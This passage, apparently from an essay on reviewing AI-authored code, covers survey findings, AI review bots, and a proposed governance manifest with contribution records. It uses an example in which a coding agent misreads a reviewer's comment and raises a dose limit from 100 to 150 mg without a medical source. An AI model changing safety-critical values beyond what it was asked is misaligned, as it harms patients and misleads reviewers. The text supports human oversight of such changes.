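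Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report further answers from 239 practitioners, apparently the same people. Twenty-nine per cent gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-authored code, and 15 per cent gave it for human-written code. Fifty-five per cent said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve AI-authored code, compared with 28.5 per cent for human-written code. Carla might have caught the error this way, by asking what the program would do at 110, 130 and 149 mg and whether each dose was safe.

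These are reports of what people do or would do, and a busy reviewer may do less. About 78 per cent of the respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Any rule that adds to the reviewer's work will therefore leave less time for a growing queue. Several reviewers sent work back to the contributor, asking for smaller changes or wanting to know who had read the generated code before they would look at it themselves.

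Another response is to let AI do a first review. The Linux kernel has introduced a review bot called Sashiko, and its developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems, according to Posch. Some practitioners in the survey also used AI to catch common mistakes so that people could concentrate on design and risk. This saves time, but Manji points out that someone who checks only what an agent found may miss what the agent missed. If the agent didn't question the dose, Carla would still have to think to question it herself.

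Reviewers also suggested asking for different evidence depending on the risk. A third of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules were of this kind. One person wanted AI-generated changes to a database to come with a plan for undoing them. For the dose warning, the equivalent rule would require anyone who changes a dose limit to cite a medical source. This takes much less work than asking for more evidence about every change, and contributors know what to prepare.

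### Writing the rules into the project

A project can put such requirements in a file that both people and agents read. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, looked for such requirements in 50 GitHub repositories. They found many instructions to help agents build and test code, but no project had a complete set of rules on what evidence an agent-assisted change needs, who must confirm it and what should hold it back. They designed a file for these rules, called the Agent Governance Manifest.

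The manifest sorts parts of a project into risk zones and lists the evidence each zone requires. When someone prepares a change, her agent assembles the evidence and notes anything missing. She then confirms her part, and the maintainer checks the package and decides whether to accept the change. For the pharmacy program, dose limits could go into the highest-risk zone, which would require a medical source. Ben's complaint might still lead the agent to choose 150 mg, but Carla would see "medical source: missing" beside it.

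In a controlled test, 15 people reviewed contributions with and without materials based on the manifest. They identified the correct risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the materials and in 15 of 37 without them. They rated how well supported they were in the review at 6.14 out of 7 with the materials and 3.27 without. In a separate test, another 15 people used agents to prepare evidence packages for 45 tasks. All 45 packages represented the main points correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check.

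The difference is large for such a small test, but it is mainly evidence that people find information more easily when someone has organised it for them. Reviewers who know that a change is high-risk may look harder for mistakes, or they may trust a neat package of evidence and look less. Gao and colleagues' figures on risk labels don't show which happens. The contributor's confirmation could also become another routine click, particularly since her agent has already filled in everything else. A project would learn more by planting a few wrong numbers, such as an unsafe dose limit in a test copy of the program, and counting how many reviewers catch them with and without the manifest.

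### A record for the dose warning

A short contribution record attached to the pull request can combine several of these rules. Suppose someone asks Ben before the merge what he meant, Carla has only checked that the program runs, and Ana agrees to answer for the warning. The record might look like this.

| Entry | Dose warning, change from 100 mg to 150 mg | Who or what can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
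| Task | Ana asked for a warning when the dose is too high, and started the agent. | Log |
| Comment | Ben wrote, "This warning fires too often." | Log |
| Intent | Ben wanted fewer needless warnings. He was not asking for a different dose limit. | Ben |
| Remedy | The agent chose to raise the threshold to 150 mg. | Log for the change; Ana and Ben to confirm that neither suggested the figure elsewhere |
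| Checks | The program runs and its tests pass. Nobody has compared 150 mg with a medical source. | Log for the tests; Carla for the rest |
| Approval | Carla has not approved yet. | Log for the account and time; Carla to confirm that the decision is hers |
| Errors | Ana will answer questions and see that mistakes are corrected. Her manager takes over if she leaves. | Ana and her manager |

An agent could draft most of this in seconds from the pull request and the session log. It could copy Ben's words exactly, but it would have to guess his intent, and it had already guessed wrong once, so Ben should write or correct that entry himself. Carla and Ana should confirm their entries from accounts that no agent can use, as Manji recommends for approvals. Otherwise the agent could commit Ana to correcting mistakes she doesn't know about.

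The record is most useful before the merge. Carla would learn from Ben's entry that the agent had misunderstood him, and from the entry on checks that nobody had looked up the dose. She could then send the change back or ask a pharmacist. If she approved it anyway, the final record would show her name and the time in place of "has not approved yet", next to a statement that nobody had checked the dose. She might find that harder than clicking "Approve" with no such record.

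If the same record were filled in after the missed warning, it would mostly help the pharmacy find Ana. Ben's account of what he meant would also be less reliable, because he would know what had happened to the patient.

Seven entries are too many for a corrected spelling mistake, and people who had to fill them in for every change would soon start copying the previous record. The team could require the record only for files on a short list, starting with the dose limits. To publish the record outside the company, the team would need Ben's permission to use his name, or it could call him "a reviewer" and keep the rest. The entry for errors has to give a real name or a staffed contact point, because "the team" would still leave the pharmacy with no one specific to contact. If nobody agrees to be that contact, Carla should leave the pull request open.
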